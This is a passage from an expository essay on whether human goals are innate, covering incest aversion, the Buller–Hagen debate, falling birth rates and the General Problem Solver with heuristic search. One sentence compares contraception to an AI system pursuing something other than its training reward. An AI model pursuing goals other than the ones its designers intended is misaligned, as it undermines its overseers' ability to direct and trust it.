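Later results are mixed. *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood* reports that in a large sample of Finns both signs were associated with closer contact and more help between adult siblings, but it doesn't cover incest. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* describes a smaller study of women, in which years spent living with a sister were associated with stronger disgust and moral judgement but years with a brother were not, the reverse of the 2003 result. The assumption that animals generally avoid mating with relatives is also less secure than it was. The Scientist describes a review of nearly 140 experiments on 88 species, including humans, that found little evidence that animals avoid relatives when choosing mates. Many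 animals may rarely meet their relatives as adults and so have little need for an aversion, but human brothers and sisters often meet as adults.

Even a well-established aversion wouldn't fully explain the taboo. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas discusses two gaps. The first, which he calls the representation problem, is that the aversion concerns people one grew up with, while the taboo concerns siblings, including those who grew up apart. The second, which he calls the moralization problem, is that finding something disgusting is different from thinking that nobody should do it. Cofnas concludes that biology doesn't tightly constrain how moral rules develop.

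So incest aversion is a fairly good example of a specialised evolved motive. But it is only one motive, and because it is an aversion, it rules out a behaviour without determining what a person will want to do instead.

### Whether a few criteria would be enough

Some psychologists think that newborns start with perhaps only a sense of how pleasant or unpleasant things are and how aroused they feel, and that culture builds the emotions from there. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, rejects this view because it doesn't cover hunger and thirst. Something also has to make sugar pleasant and a burn unpleasant before anyone has taught the child about them.

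Carruthers thinks people share separate motivational systems with other animals, including ones for food, water, warmth, threats, aggression, mating and care of the young. All of them produce a common currency of good and bad, so an animal can trade one motive off against another. Bees, for example, will tolerate more heat to get a stronger sugar solution.

He also argues that these systems learn by different rules. People often need to try a new taste many times before they like it, but one bout of vomiting can put them off chicken salad for good. The disgust system apparently links the illness to a likely cause among recent meals, in this case the chicken, so other salads remain as appealing as before. A single general learning process probably wouldn't make these distinctions, which counts against the idea of a few criteria plus one all-purpose learner, at least for the needs that humans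 share with other animals. Carruthers concludes that nativism, the belief in innate mental structure, is "massively true" of the human mind considered as a primate mind. He treats the distinctively human part as a further question.

Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, are more cautious about numbers. They describe how evolutionary biologists divided the problem of surviving and reproducing into smaller ones, such as choosing a mate, avoiding predators and exchanging favours. Evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides then assumed that the mind has a mechanism for each. Nettle and Scott-Phillips call this assumption a gambit. It has been useful for generating hypotheses, but natural selection may not have divided the mind the way biologists divided the problem.

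Nettle and Scott-Phillips note that a psychology with a few broad mechanisms would be just as evolutionary as one with many specialized mechanisms. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, for instance, argues that culture builds many abilities that others consider innate, including the ability to understand other people's thoughts. But she thinks babies are born with what she calls a starter kit, which includes social motivations, an interest in faces and voices, and general abilities such as associative learning and working memory. Nettle and Scott-Phillips don't endorse the broad view, because they aren't sure that a few general devices could do everything a mind does, but they think the dispute is about which abilities belong in the kit.

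A small kit would be enough for the argument from value, as long as it included some motivations. Even a larger kit wouldn't show that people's goals are fixed, because learning can create new final goals. Carruthers mentions children who eat broccoli dipped in sugar or peanut butter and eventually come to enjoy it on its own. If their liking had remained instrumental, it should have disappeared when the sugar did, just as the wish for the car keys disappeared when the earthquake destroyed the chocolate. Their liking started from a built-in preference for sweetness but no longer depends on it.

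A learned taste for broccoli fits the innate-goal model, since broccoli is food and the model allows for learned goals that derive from built-in criteria. But if people can keep values after the reasons they acquired them are gone, a defender of the model has to explain how far those values can drift before their origin stops telling us much about them. For example, knowing that a mathematician's interest in prime numbers began with praise from a parent doesn't let us predict what the mathematician will work on next.

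### Evolutionary functions and human motives

Evolutionary explanations are easy to misread as claims about what people secretly want. In the essay *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*, the philosopher David Buller accused evolutionary psychologists of encouraging this mistake. Ed Hagen, an evolutionary psychologist, reprinted the essay with his own replies in *Response to Buller*.

Buller traces the mistake to the phrase "in order to", which can describe either a goal an animal has in mind or one biologists attribute to it, a distinction Okasha drew. Someone who goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream is thinking of ice cream. A male lion that kills cubs in order to make their mother fertile again needn't be thinking of her fertility. He need only be descended from lions that left more offspring because they did the same. If we mix up the two senses, we mistake an effect that explains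 why a motive evolved for a second, hidden motive behind it.

One of Buller's examples concerns the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon rainforest. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson compared infanticide across cultures and argued that when parents kill infants, they almost always do so in circumstances where it improves their reproductive prospects, such as when they can't feed the child. The one clear exception they found was among the Yanomamö, where a taboo forbids a woman to have sex from the time she knows she is pregnant until she has weaned the child. Some young couples killed their babies so that they could resume sex sooner. Daly and Wilson thought this contradicted what evolutionary theory predicts. Buller replies that these killings are puzzling only if people want sex as a means to having children. If they want it for its own sake, it isn't surprising that they sometimes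 pursue it at the expense of reproduction.

Hagen thinks this misses what puzzled Daly and Wilson. Parents also have an evolved motive to care for their children, and we would expect natural selection to have made it stronger than the desire to have sex a few months earlier. The puzzle is why the desire for sex prevailed. Buller seems right about what the couples wanted, and Hagen seems right that evolutionary theory can still predict how strong motives are, although in this case the prediction failed and he has no explanation.

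Buller and Hagen disagree less about whether people have unconscious motives to reproduce. Buller asks why, if they do, men don't "accidentally" slip out of condoms more often and women don't forget more of their pills. Hagen agrees that inferring such motives is an error, and that some prominent researchers have made it, but he denies that the field depends on it. In another of Buller's examples, women prefer men with symmetrical bodies, supposedly because symmetry is a sign of good genes. He says a woman could act on this information only if she wanted a partner with good genes. Hagen answers that she wants an attractive partner. Her brain responds to symmetry without her knowing it, and the link between symmetry and genes explains why that response evolved.

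Hagen also argues that nobody could maximise their fitness, because only the future will reveal how many descendants they leave. This seems too strong. Investors can't know future share prices either, but they can still aim to make as much money as possible. People's behaviour is better evidence that they don't aim at fitness. The psychologist David Buss, whom Buller quotes, asks why, if they did, men aren't all lining up to donate to sperm banks.

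Evolutionary psychologists call people adaptation executors, not fitness maximisers. People act on tendencies that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those tendencies still have that effect. A couple who use contraception, for example, are acting on a desire for sex that evolved because it led to children, rather than failing at a hidden goal of having them. Similarly, an AI system may go on pursuing something other than the reward its designers trained it on.

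This means a critic can't refute the innate-goal model just by finding people who do things that reduce their number of descendants. It also means defenders can't explain a monk or a mountaineer by saying that each is "really" trying to spread his genes. They have to name a motive the person actually has, such as a desire for status, and, as with the behaviourists' extra drives, find separate evidence for it.

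Asking the person won't always provide that evidence. Hagen imagines three men who are angry with their partners. One says that women shouldn't be out at night, another that his partner had promised to cook dinner, and the third that he is jealous of his partner's friendship with another man. Hagen suspects that all three are jealous and that the first two may not fully realise it. Any hidden motive here would be jealousy, and an observer could test for it by checking whether the first man gets just as angry when his sister stays out late.

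## Whether innate goals can explain falling birth rates

If natural selection gave people any goals, some of them ought to lead to having children. Yet birth rates have fallen by more than half across much of the world, in some countries in less than a generation. Prudkov thinks it obvious that innate goals can't explain rapid changes in the behavior of a person or a society. Births are a good test of this argument because selection acts on them directly.

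### How fast births have fallen

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if today's birth rates for women of each age lasted throughout her life. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its population steady without migration. The world as a whole needs slightly more, because more children die young in poor countries.

StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* puts the world's fertility rate at about 5.3 births per woman in 1963. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that the rate is at most 2.19 in 2026, just under the roughly 2.20 they think the world needs to replace its population, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They admit that a gap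 this small could be a measurement error, but they found a long-run decline in fertility in 219 of 236 countries and territories.

Iran's government has reversed its policy on births twice. Malay Mail's *Not enough money, not enough optimism* (2025) says it encouraged births during the war with Iraq in the 1980s, when women had more than six children on average, and then urged couples to stop at two. The government also handed out free contraceptives, according to Zee News' *Iran Fertility Rate Fall*. The fertility rate fell below replacement in less than two decades, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, which draws on a CNN report. The government now wants more babies again and offers marriage loans, housing benefits and longer maternity leave. But Ali (2026), in *Iran’s population could fall to 31 million*, reports a fertility rate of only 1.34 for the year to March 2026.

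South Korea's fertility rate fell even further, from about six in the 1950s, according to Zee News, to 0.7 in the third quarter of 2023, which KBS World reported as a record low. It has since recovered slightly, to 0.80 in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026) and 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). Officials attribute the extra births to more marriages, warmer attitudes to having children and a larger number of people in their thirties. The larger number of people in their thirties can't explain much of the rise in the rate, because the rate already adjusts for the number of women at each age.

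Delay explains part of the fall, but it can't explain a drop from six children per woman to one. Between 2020 and 2025, yearly births per 1,000 South Korean women aged 25 to 29 dropped from 30.6 to 21.2, while among women aged 35 to 39 they rose from 42.3 to 52.1. A woman who has her baby at 36 instead of 28 lowers the birth rate now and raises it later, even though she has the same number of children.

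Genetic change can't explain the fall in birth rates either. Iran went from large families to below-replacement fertility in less than 27 years, the average age at which an Iranian woman now has her first child. Selection would also have favored larger families, since women who inherit a tendency to want them should leave more daughters than other women. And South Korea's birth rate rose by more than a quarter in the three years to 2026, although nearly everyone who had a baby in that period was already an adult when it began.

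### Cultural and biological rates of change

Researchers had often assumed that culture changes faster than bodies do, but hardly anyone had measured it. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. He expressed both in a unit called the darwin:

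rate = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average size of something at two dates, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years.

Both kinds of change look faster over short periods, partly because increases and decreases cancel out over long ones. Perreault therefore compared them over equal periods. A typical artefact measurement changes by about 2% in one year, and a typical animal measurement by a little over 1%. Over a thousand years, the figures are about 42% and 6%. Artefacts also changed faster when he counted in generations instead of years, taking a human generation to be 20 years.

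Perreault's fitted lines give a change of about 10% for artefacts and 3% for animals over forty years. Iran's fertility rate fell by about 80% in roughly that time. The comparison is loose, since it sets an extreme case against averages and births against the sizes of objects, but it gives an idea of how unusual the fall was.

The biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues found that culture changes more slowly than people tend to think. The pop songs, novels, medical articles and cars they tracked changed about as fast as a dozen kinds of animal, according to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020). Perreault replied that the animals had generations of about a year, so a fair comparison would use a species that reproduces as slowly as humans do. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of his cultural objects changes faster than human biology.

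Culture can also stay the same for centuries. Perreault notes that Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. And none of these measurements tracks people's goals. Hunters who switch to longer arrowheads, for example, presumably still want meat.

### The argument from rapid change

Applied to births, Prudkov's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection fixes people's innate goals, which hardly change over a few generations.
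2. If innate goals determined how people behave, behaviour would hardly change over a few generations either.
3. People's behaviour, including how many children they have, can change greatly within one generation.
4. So innate goals don't determine how people behave.
5. So people form goals that have no innate basis.

The first premise seems true. Carruthers cites evidence that most human genetic change in the past 10,000 years has been related to diet and the immune system. The birth figures support the third premise. But the second is false, because a fixed goal can produce different behaviour, just as a chess program with one fixed goal can play very different games. The last step doesn't follow either, since behaviour could depend on both innate goals and circumstances without anyone forming a new goal.

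To explain that last step, Prudkov suggests that early in human evolution, probably through a mutation, our ancestors became able to pursue something for a long time without a drive pushing them. In his account, one person could then invent a goal and others could pick it up through communication and imitation, so people could adapt without waiting for genetic change. Language and abstract thought developed later to serve these goals. He thinks only humans can form goals with no innate basis, and his examples include celibacy, political hunger strikes and a scholar's decades of curiosity about archaeology but not astronomy.

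The hunger strike is a weak example. Strikers typically want a government to give way and will eat if it does, so the fast is a means, and their cause may appeal to some evolved motive such as loyalty to a group. Neither overriding hunger nor celibacy is unique to humans. Male emperor penguins go without food for more than two months while they incubate an egg, and most ants never reproduce. Prudkov needs an example of someone who gives up food or children for something that no evolved motive would lead them to want, and it's hard to tell from the outside whether a monk is one.

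Prudkov also says that innate drives and social stereotypes together determine what most people do, and that only a small minority have long-term goals strong enough to resist both. But birth rates depend on millions of ordinary couples. Even if he's right about the monk, the fall in births could come entirely from the drives and stereotypes that he thinks determine what everyone else does.

### Old motives in new conditions

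Prudkov cites Buller in support of his claim about rapid change, but Buller's point that people want sex for its own sake supports the case for innate goals. Natural selection may never have needed to give people a wish for a certain number of children, because a desire for sex and affection for babies once they arrived would have produced plenty.

Contraception separates sex from reproduction. Suppose a couple values sex at 5 and another baby at −3 (the numbers are invented). Without contraception, they can abstain and get 0, or have sex and a baby and get 2, so they have the baby. With contraception, they can have sex without a baby and get 5. They stop having children even though their values have not changed.

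This explains how people can have fewer children, but not why they see another child as a burden. A defender of fixed goals can point to other evolved motives that compete with parenthood. The psychologist Douglas Kenrick lists friendship, self-protection, status, finding and keeping a mate, and bringing up children among the goals that reproduction requires, and says they sometimes require conflicting behaviour. A woman in Seoul who waits for a permanent job before having a baby may be giving up some of one goal to achieve more of another.

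Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick offer a similar explanation, which they call speculative. They think modern societies have made it easier to remain childless and made large families more expensive, through long education, demanding careers and high expectations of what parents will do for each child. Young Iranians also talk about costs. One, quoted by Ali, said that "getting married in Iran is harder than flying to the moon."

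The explanation is plausible, but it would also have fitted the opposite result. If births had risen, a defender could have said that the motive to raise children was stronger than the others. The behaviourists had the same problem when they added a drive to explain each new finding. To avoid it, researchers would have to measure how much people care about status, comfort and children, and then use those measurements to predict which of them will have more children when housing gets cheaper.

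### Evoked culture

Besides changing the price of children, conditions might trigger different responses that humans have already evolved. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides imagine that aliens replace every human being with a jukebox. All the jukeboxes contain the same songs and the same program, which picks a song according to the place, date and time. The jukeboxes in one city all play the same song, those in another city play a different one, and the songs change from year to year. Each jukebox is responding to its own surroundings, but a visitor might conclude that the machines were copying their neighbours.

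Tooby and Cosmides call differences that arise in this way evoked culture, as distinct from culture that people pick up from each other. On this account, everyone would inherit the same conditional rule about births, perhaps to have many children when many are likely to die, and to have few and invest heavily in each when children are likely to survive and need years of training. Birth rates could then fall steeply within a generation without any change in the innate rule.

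The breadth of the decline fits this idea quite well. Qazinform reports recent fertility rates of 0.87 for Thailand, 1.01 for Colombia and 1.51 for Mexico, countries with different religions, languages and family customs. But the theory needs to specify in advance what the rule responds to. Child survival and girls' schooling are better candidates than wealth or hardship alone, since the decline has reached both rich South Korea and Iran, which has endured decades of sanctions, and Iranians had large families during a war. However, a link between schooling and smaller families would also fit the view that girls learn new ambitions at school.

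Contact between people offers a way to test whether culture is evoked by local conditions or learned from others. If it is evoked, two towns with similar incomes, schools and clinics should have similar birth rates even if their residents have no contact. If people learn from each other, a new example can change behaviour in a town where conditions have stayed the same.

### Learning what to want from other people

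Television in Brazil came close to providing such an experiment. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea, in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), studied the spread of Rede Globo, the network that made most of the country's soap operas. Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960. In 115 soaps shown between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had only one.

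Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, so the researchers could compare how births changed in places that had it and places that didn't yet. Its arrival lowered a woman's chance of having a baby in a given year by roughly half a percentage point, or about 5% of the average. The effect was largest among poorer women and those in their middle and later childbearing years. Parents in areas with the signal were also more likely to name their babies after soap characters, which suggests that they were paying attention to the soaps and not just spending time in front of the television.

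An effect of 5% is small compared with the national decline, so the soaps can't have been the main cause. But the effect is hard to explain as evoked culture, because a broadcast doesn't make children more likely to survive or schools more expensive. A defender of that explanation could say that viewers mistook the characters for neighbours and took their small families as a sign of local conditions. That may be true, but it would still mean that viewers were learning from other people, even if those people were fictional.

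Carruthers thinks humans have innate dispositions for this kind of learning. People copy what most of those around them do. They also copy people with prestige, often indiscriminately, which is why fans wear what a famous athlete wears. They tend to assume that whatever is common is right, and they come to value following their group's norms for its own sake. Carruthers argues that selection favoured valuing norms this way because people who merely went along with a norm would break it more often, and others would notice that they didn't mean it.

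Carruthers proposes that people acquire values from others through the effect of beliefs on feelings. People enjoy a wine more if they think it's expensive, and a sugar pill can relieve pain in someone who expects it to. Similarly, seeing others choose something or hearing them praise it leads a person to believe it is good, which makes it feel better. The feeling can last, and other people's approval then strengthens it. Carruthers considers this system innate, but it works on values of every kind, so it doesn't determine in advance what anyone will value.

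On this account, a Brazilian girl who grows up admiring women with small families may come to want a small family for its own sake. Her goal would be new, even though the learning system that produced it was very old. A defender of the innate-goal model could derive her goal from a built-in criterion such as "value what the people around you value", but the same criterion would have led her to want a large family if she had grown up in her grandmother's village. Carruthers accepts that this criterion can even sustain norms that harm people, such as child sacrifice. If every such value counts as derived from an innate goal, the innate-goal model is compatible with anything the people in a society might want.

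Carruthers's theory mainly predicts how values spread, for example that people will copy the majority and the prestigious. It explains less about where new values start. Prudkov's theory is partly about people who pursue something before those around them approve of it, such as the writers of the soap operas.

### What would show that the goals have changed

The fall in births refutes the idea that innate goals fix behaviour, though few evolutionary psychologists believe that. It refutes the idea that *final* goals are fixed only if people have come to want something new for its own sake, which the Brazilian study doesn't establish. The soaps may have changed what women wanted, or they may have shown women that a small family was a good way to get the money, freedom and romance they already wanted. In the expected-utility formula, the first would be a change in U and the second a change in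 P, and either could lower the birth rate.

Asking people how many children they want would help a little in finding out whether the goal has changed. If South Koreans with one child still want two, something is stopping them, and the goal may be the same. But people who say they want one may mean they can only afford one, so researchers also need to see what happens when the obstacles disappear. Iran's loans and benefits are a poor test because many Iranians say the amounts are too small to matter. A big lottery prize would be a better test. If winners then have more children than people who bought the same tickets and lost, cost was holding them back. If they don't, cost probably wasn't the reason, although they might still be protecting their time or careers.

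Researchers could also compare women who grew up in different countries but now live in the same city, with similar jobs and access to the same clinics. If innate motives are responding to present conditions, the women's birth rates should soon converge. If the women learned to value a certain kind of family, the differences should last longer. Lasting differences could also come from different beliefs about the advantages and disadvantages of having children, so researchers would need to check whether they persist among women with the same beliefs. Learned goals are easier to test in a laboratory, where experimenters can give someone a new goal, remove its reward and see whether the person still pursues it.

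## The General Problem Solver and intelligence as search

People have to find ways to reach their goals, wherever those goals come from. A couple in Seoul who want a bigger flat before they have a child may have picked up that wish from their friends, but they still have to work out how to pay for the flat. The search model is a theory of how people find ways to reach their goals, and its best-known version is a computer program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS.

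Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s to explain human thinking. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958. *The Problems with Problem Solving*, by the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson (2012), describes what behaviourism had left unexplained. Behaviourists traced every mental connection to past experience, which implied that an animal in a wholly unfamiliar situation could only act at random. But people often solve unfamiliar problems with far less trial and error than that. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought an explanation of how people do this should be a program that solves the same problems by the same steps. They didn't let the program use abilities that people lack, such as very fast arithmetic.

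### States, operators and problem spaces

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs, A, B and C, and three discs of different sizes. The discs start on A with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get them all to C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a disc on top of a smaller one.

A state is a situation the solver could be in, here one arrangement of the discs. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order of discs that share a peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, such as moving the small disc from A to B. An operator can have preconditions, which must hold before the solver can use it. For example, a disc can move only if nothing is on top of it.

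The problem space is the solver's representation of the states, operators, starting state and goal. In *Human Problem Solving* (1971), Simon and Newell distinguish it from the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it. Two people can represent the same task in different problem spaces. Solving the problem means finding a path through the space from the starting state to the goal.

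### Means-ends analysis

GPS looked for this path by means-ends analysis. It needed five things before it could start, which Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists as a description of the goal or a test for it, a set of terms for describing states, the operators and their preconditions, the kinds of difference that can exist between two states, and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. It then repeated a cycle:

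1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick an important difference. If there is none, stop.
2. Look up an operator that reduces this difference.
3. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it and go back to step 1.
4. If they don't hold, make them a subgoal and run the same cycle on that.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the most important difference is that the large disc is on A instead of C. Moving it to C would remove the difference, but the program can't do that until the other two discs are on B. It makes moving them there a subgoal and starts with the medium disc. The small disc is on top of the medium one and can't go to B because the medium disc has to go there, so the program must move the small disc to C, which it can do immediately.

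| Move | Action | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small disc, A to C | Frees the medium disc and leaves B empty |
| 2 | Medium disc, A to B | Frees the large disc |
| 3 | Small disc, C to B | Clears C |
| 4 | Large disc, A to C | Removes the most important difference |
| 5 | Small disc, B to A | Frees the medium disc and leaves C open to it |
| 6 | Medium disc, B to C | Removes the next difference |
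| 7 | Small disc, A to C | Removes the last difference |

The minimum is seven moves. The two smaller discs must be together on B before the large disc can reach C, which takes three moves. Moving the large disc takes one, and moving the smaller discs onto it takes another three. By the same reasoning, a tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Move 3 shows why the subgoals are useful. Suppose a simpler program counted the discs on C and rejected any move that lowered the count. After move 2 it would be stuck, able only to move the medium disc back and forth between A and B. GPS takes the small disc off C, even though the disc has to end up there, because its current subgoal is to clear C.

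### Comparing the program with people

Newell and Simon (1961) presented GPS as a simulation of human thought. To test such claims, they asked people to think aloud while solving problems. They used each transcript to infer which states and operators the person was considering, and looked for rules that would have made the same choices. Then they turned the rules into a program and compared its steps with the person's.

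They found that GPS matched people's behavior fairly well in formal logic, where people had to turn one expression into another by applying permitted rules. Like GPS, people often compared the expression they had with the one they wanted, noticed a difference and looked for a rule that would remove it. They also planned by ignoring some details at first. Versions of GPS could plan this way too, but in a separate, simplified problem space, while people moved back and forth between the plan and the details.

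In another puzzle, each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The solver knows only that D is 5. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to pair the other nine letters with the remaining nine digits, and trying them all at five a minute would take about 50 days. Many people finish in ten minutes or less because they start with the columns they know most about. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In another column, O plus E gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9. Since T is 0, E is 9.

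Simon and Newell reported that people filled in the letters in roughly the order this method requires. They took this as evidence that people work on one thing at a time and can keep only a little in mind. But anyone who solves the sum without guessing has to follow more or less that order, so many different programs would have matched what people did. Simon and Newell themselves thought that people's behaviour on such puzzles reveals more about the puzzle than about the people solving it.

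GPS was a worse match for how people solve a river-crossing puzzle. Three hobbits and three orcs have to cross in a boat that holds two, and the orcs must never outnumber the hobbits on either bank. James Greeno found in 1974 that people solved it in short runs of correct forward moves, without the many subgoals that GPS would have built. Ohlsson adds that different people often solve the same problem in quite different ways. He concludes that GPS failed as a general theory of human problem solving because people don't use one strategy for every problem.

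By 1971, Simon and Newell had concluded that means-ends analysis was only one of several methods people use. The psychologist John Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still considered means-ends analysis a good general description of human thought, but wanted to add something like Hull's habit strength to explain why people improve with practice.

Ohlsson thinks the broader idea that people search has survived and could hardly be wrong. Anyone who faces an unfamiliar problem will sometimes choose badly, and must then try something else or give up. If so, we learn very little from the bare claim that people search, because the same is true of a rat in a maze. The search model becomes informative when it specifies how much people search and what guides them.

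### Combinatorial explosion

If a solver has *b* options at each step and a plan takes *d* steps, there are *b*ᵈ possible sequences. This exponential growth is called combinatorial explosion. The three-disc Tower of Hanoi allows at most three legal moves at a time, so it has no more than 3⁷ = 2,187 sequences of seven moves, all of which a computer could try in an instant.

The mathematician Claude Shannon considered the same problem in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) sets out his estimate. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black can be played in about 1,000 ways. If a game lasts 40 moves on each side, there are about 1,000⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer that checked a trillion games every second would need 10¹⁰⁸ seconds to check them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds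 old.

People reach their limit much sooner. Simon and Newell estimated from the thinking-aloud transcripts that a person can consider about ten states a minute, so a problem space with a few thousand states is effectively infinite for them. Adults find even the four-disc Tower of Hanoi, with its 81 states, fairly hard, and most find the five-disc version, with 243, very difficult.

### How heuristics reduce the search

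A heuristic is a rule or estimate that a solver uses to decide where to look first or what to ignore. A chess player who looks six half-moves ahead and considers all 30 options each time has 30⁶, or 729 million, lines to examine. One who considers only the three most promising options has 3⁶, or 729. The number still grows exponentially with each half-move, though more slowly, but people rarely need to look very far ahead.

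Heuristics work only if the problem has some structure. A good combination lock gives no sign that two of the three numbers are right, so a clever burglar does no better than a stupid one. Most problems give signs of progress, though these can be misleading. In the river-crossing puzzle, the number of travellers on the far bank is a misleading sign, because at one point two of them have to come back.

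The computer scientist Héctor Geffner, in *Selecting Actions and Making Decisions*, explains how a program can use an estimate without risking a wrong answer. Suppose it wants the shortest road from Los Angeles to New York. An algorithm that works outwards from Los Angeles to the nearest places first will find the best route to Mexico City before it gets to New York. A heuristic search algorithm instead ranks each city *s* by

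*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

Here *g*(*s*) is the distance travelled to reach the city and *h*(*s*) is the straight-line distance from there to New York. Mexico City is roughly 3,000 km from Los Angeles by road and 3,400 km from New York in a straight line, so any route through it must be at least 6,400 km long. The direct drive is about 4,500 km, so the program never has to explore routes through Mexico City. It is still guaranteed to find the shortest route, because the straight-line distance never overestimates the distance left.

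GPS's programmers had to give it a new table of differences and operators for each kind of problem, but more recent planning programs can work out their own estimates. They solve an easier version of the problem, in which actions never undo what earlier actions achieved, and use the cost of that solution as *h*. Geffner thinks this is probably the first fast and reliable way to do means-ends analysis on complex problems.

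In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed the heuristic search hypothesis as a general law of intelligence. They held that people and computers solve problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes a test. They based the hypothesis on twenty years of work with programs and human volunteers, and did not claim to have proved it.

Under the hypothesis, intelligent problem solving can involve very little search. A pupil solving 7*x* + 3 = 4*x* + 12 can subtract 4*x* from both sides, subtract 3 and divide by 3 to get *x* = 3, without trying a wrong answer. Each step removes a difference between the equation and the form "*x* = a number", so this is means-ends analysis in which the solver considers only one option at a time. Newell and Simon thought knowledge saves experts from searching in much the same way. They estimated that a chess master recognises about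 50,000 patterns, many of which immediately suggest a move.

They also wrongly doubted that brute force would ever produce good chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with the help of vastly more search than any person could do. Success at a task therefore doesn't show how much a solver searched.

All this weakens Prudkov's argument that people can't be searching because there are too many possible means. People who know roughly where to look don't have to consider most of them. But Prudkov can ask how they know where to look. Experience may explain it for familiar kinds of problems, but for unfamiliar ones the search model still needs some account of where the heuristics come from.

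### Who supplies the goal and the problem space

GPS could start only after someone had specified the goal and how to represent the problem. In experiments on people, the experimenter supplies the goal, such as moving the discs to C. Ohlsson points out that people outside the laboratory have to decide what their problem is, and one person may set out to build a flying machine when everyone else dismisses the idea. The search model can handle any goal because it does not explain why someone has that goal.

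In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) addressed part of this question by asking how a mind that does one thing at a time could serve many needs. He proposed that it has one mechanism that ends work on a goal, so that no goal takes over completely, and another that interrupts the work when something urgent happens. He linked the interruptions to emotion. A hungry woman planning a trip to the shop will stop planning once she finds an open shop, and will forget about shopping if she smells smoke. This explains how she switches between goals she already has, but not how she acquires a new one, so a defender of the innate-goal model could accept all of it.

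The choice of problem space can matter more than the search. Simon and Newell imagine a tennis club with 109 players that wants to arrange a knockout tournament with as few matches as possible. There are far too many possible draws to search, but someone who notices that each match eliminates one player, and that 108 players must be eliminated, can conclude without searching that every draw takes exactly 108 matches.

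Some critics concluded that the real problem solving is over once a person has chosen a problem space. Simon and Newell replied that, if so, only the first chess problem anyone tried would be difficult, since they could reuse the same space for the rest, yet people still find later chess problems hard. This is a good answer to the claim that search is trivial, but it doesn't explain how people choose the space. Simon and Newell admitted they had only fragmentary ideas about that.

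They did point to programs that had begun to construct problem spaces from descriptions. Tom Williams wrote one in 1965 that could read simplified rules for a card or board game and then play it legally, if not well. Simon and John Hayes later built one that read a puzzle in English and turned it into a form that a program like GPS could work on. In both cases, though, a person had written the description and put the goal in it.

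### Good enough solutions and ill-structured problems

Many real goals are also vague. Someone who wants a nice flat has no exact test for niceness and couldn't compare every flat in the city even if they had one. Simon had asked in the 1950s how simple a decision-maker's methods could be, given limited information and ability to calculate. His best-known answer was satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Herbert A. Simon* illustrates it with shoppers who look at two items in a grocery store and settle on the one that is good enough.

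Suppose 1,000 flats are available and one in ten would do. Someone who insists on the best has to see them all, while someone who takes the first acceptable one will see ten on average, even if there were a million flats. Satisficing therefore saves a lot of searching when acceptable options are common and less when they are rare. It still requires some idea of what counts as acceptable.

Simon's 1973 paper deals with problems that are vaguer still. In a well-structured problem, the solver has a definite test for a solution, can represent every state and all relevant knowledge in advance, and can do all this with a practical amount of computation. An architect designing an original house has none of these advantages. The client may specify only a budget and a number of rooms, and nobody could list in advance every material and shape the architect might consider.

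Simon argued that the architect copes by working on one part of the problem at a time. In his words, the problem is "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". Designing a house first brings to mind questions about the site, the number of floors and the frame. Later, the heating system brings to mind the temperature it must maintain and how cold the winters get. Choosing a boiler is then a fairly definite problem that something like GPS could solve. The solution changes the design, and the new design brings other requirements to mind.

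He found a similar process in a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords began with general requirements such as speed and armour. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and signals then each worked on their part, and conferences settled the conflicts between them. An architect working alone has more trouble keeping the design consistent, because a decision about the roof may break a requirement he met weeks ago and has since forgotten.

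Simon also argued that chess is less well structured than it looks. There is a best move in principle, but no player can calculate it, and each reply by the opponent changes the problem. He concluded that well-structured and ill-structured problems differ only in degree, and that AI researchers wouldn't need a fundamentally new kind of process to handle ill-structured ones.

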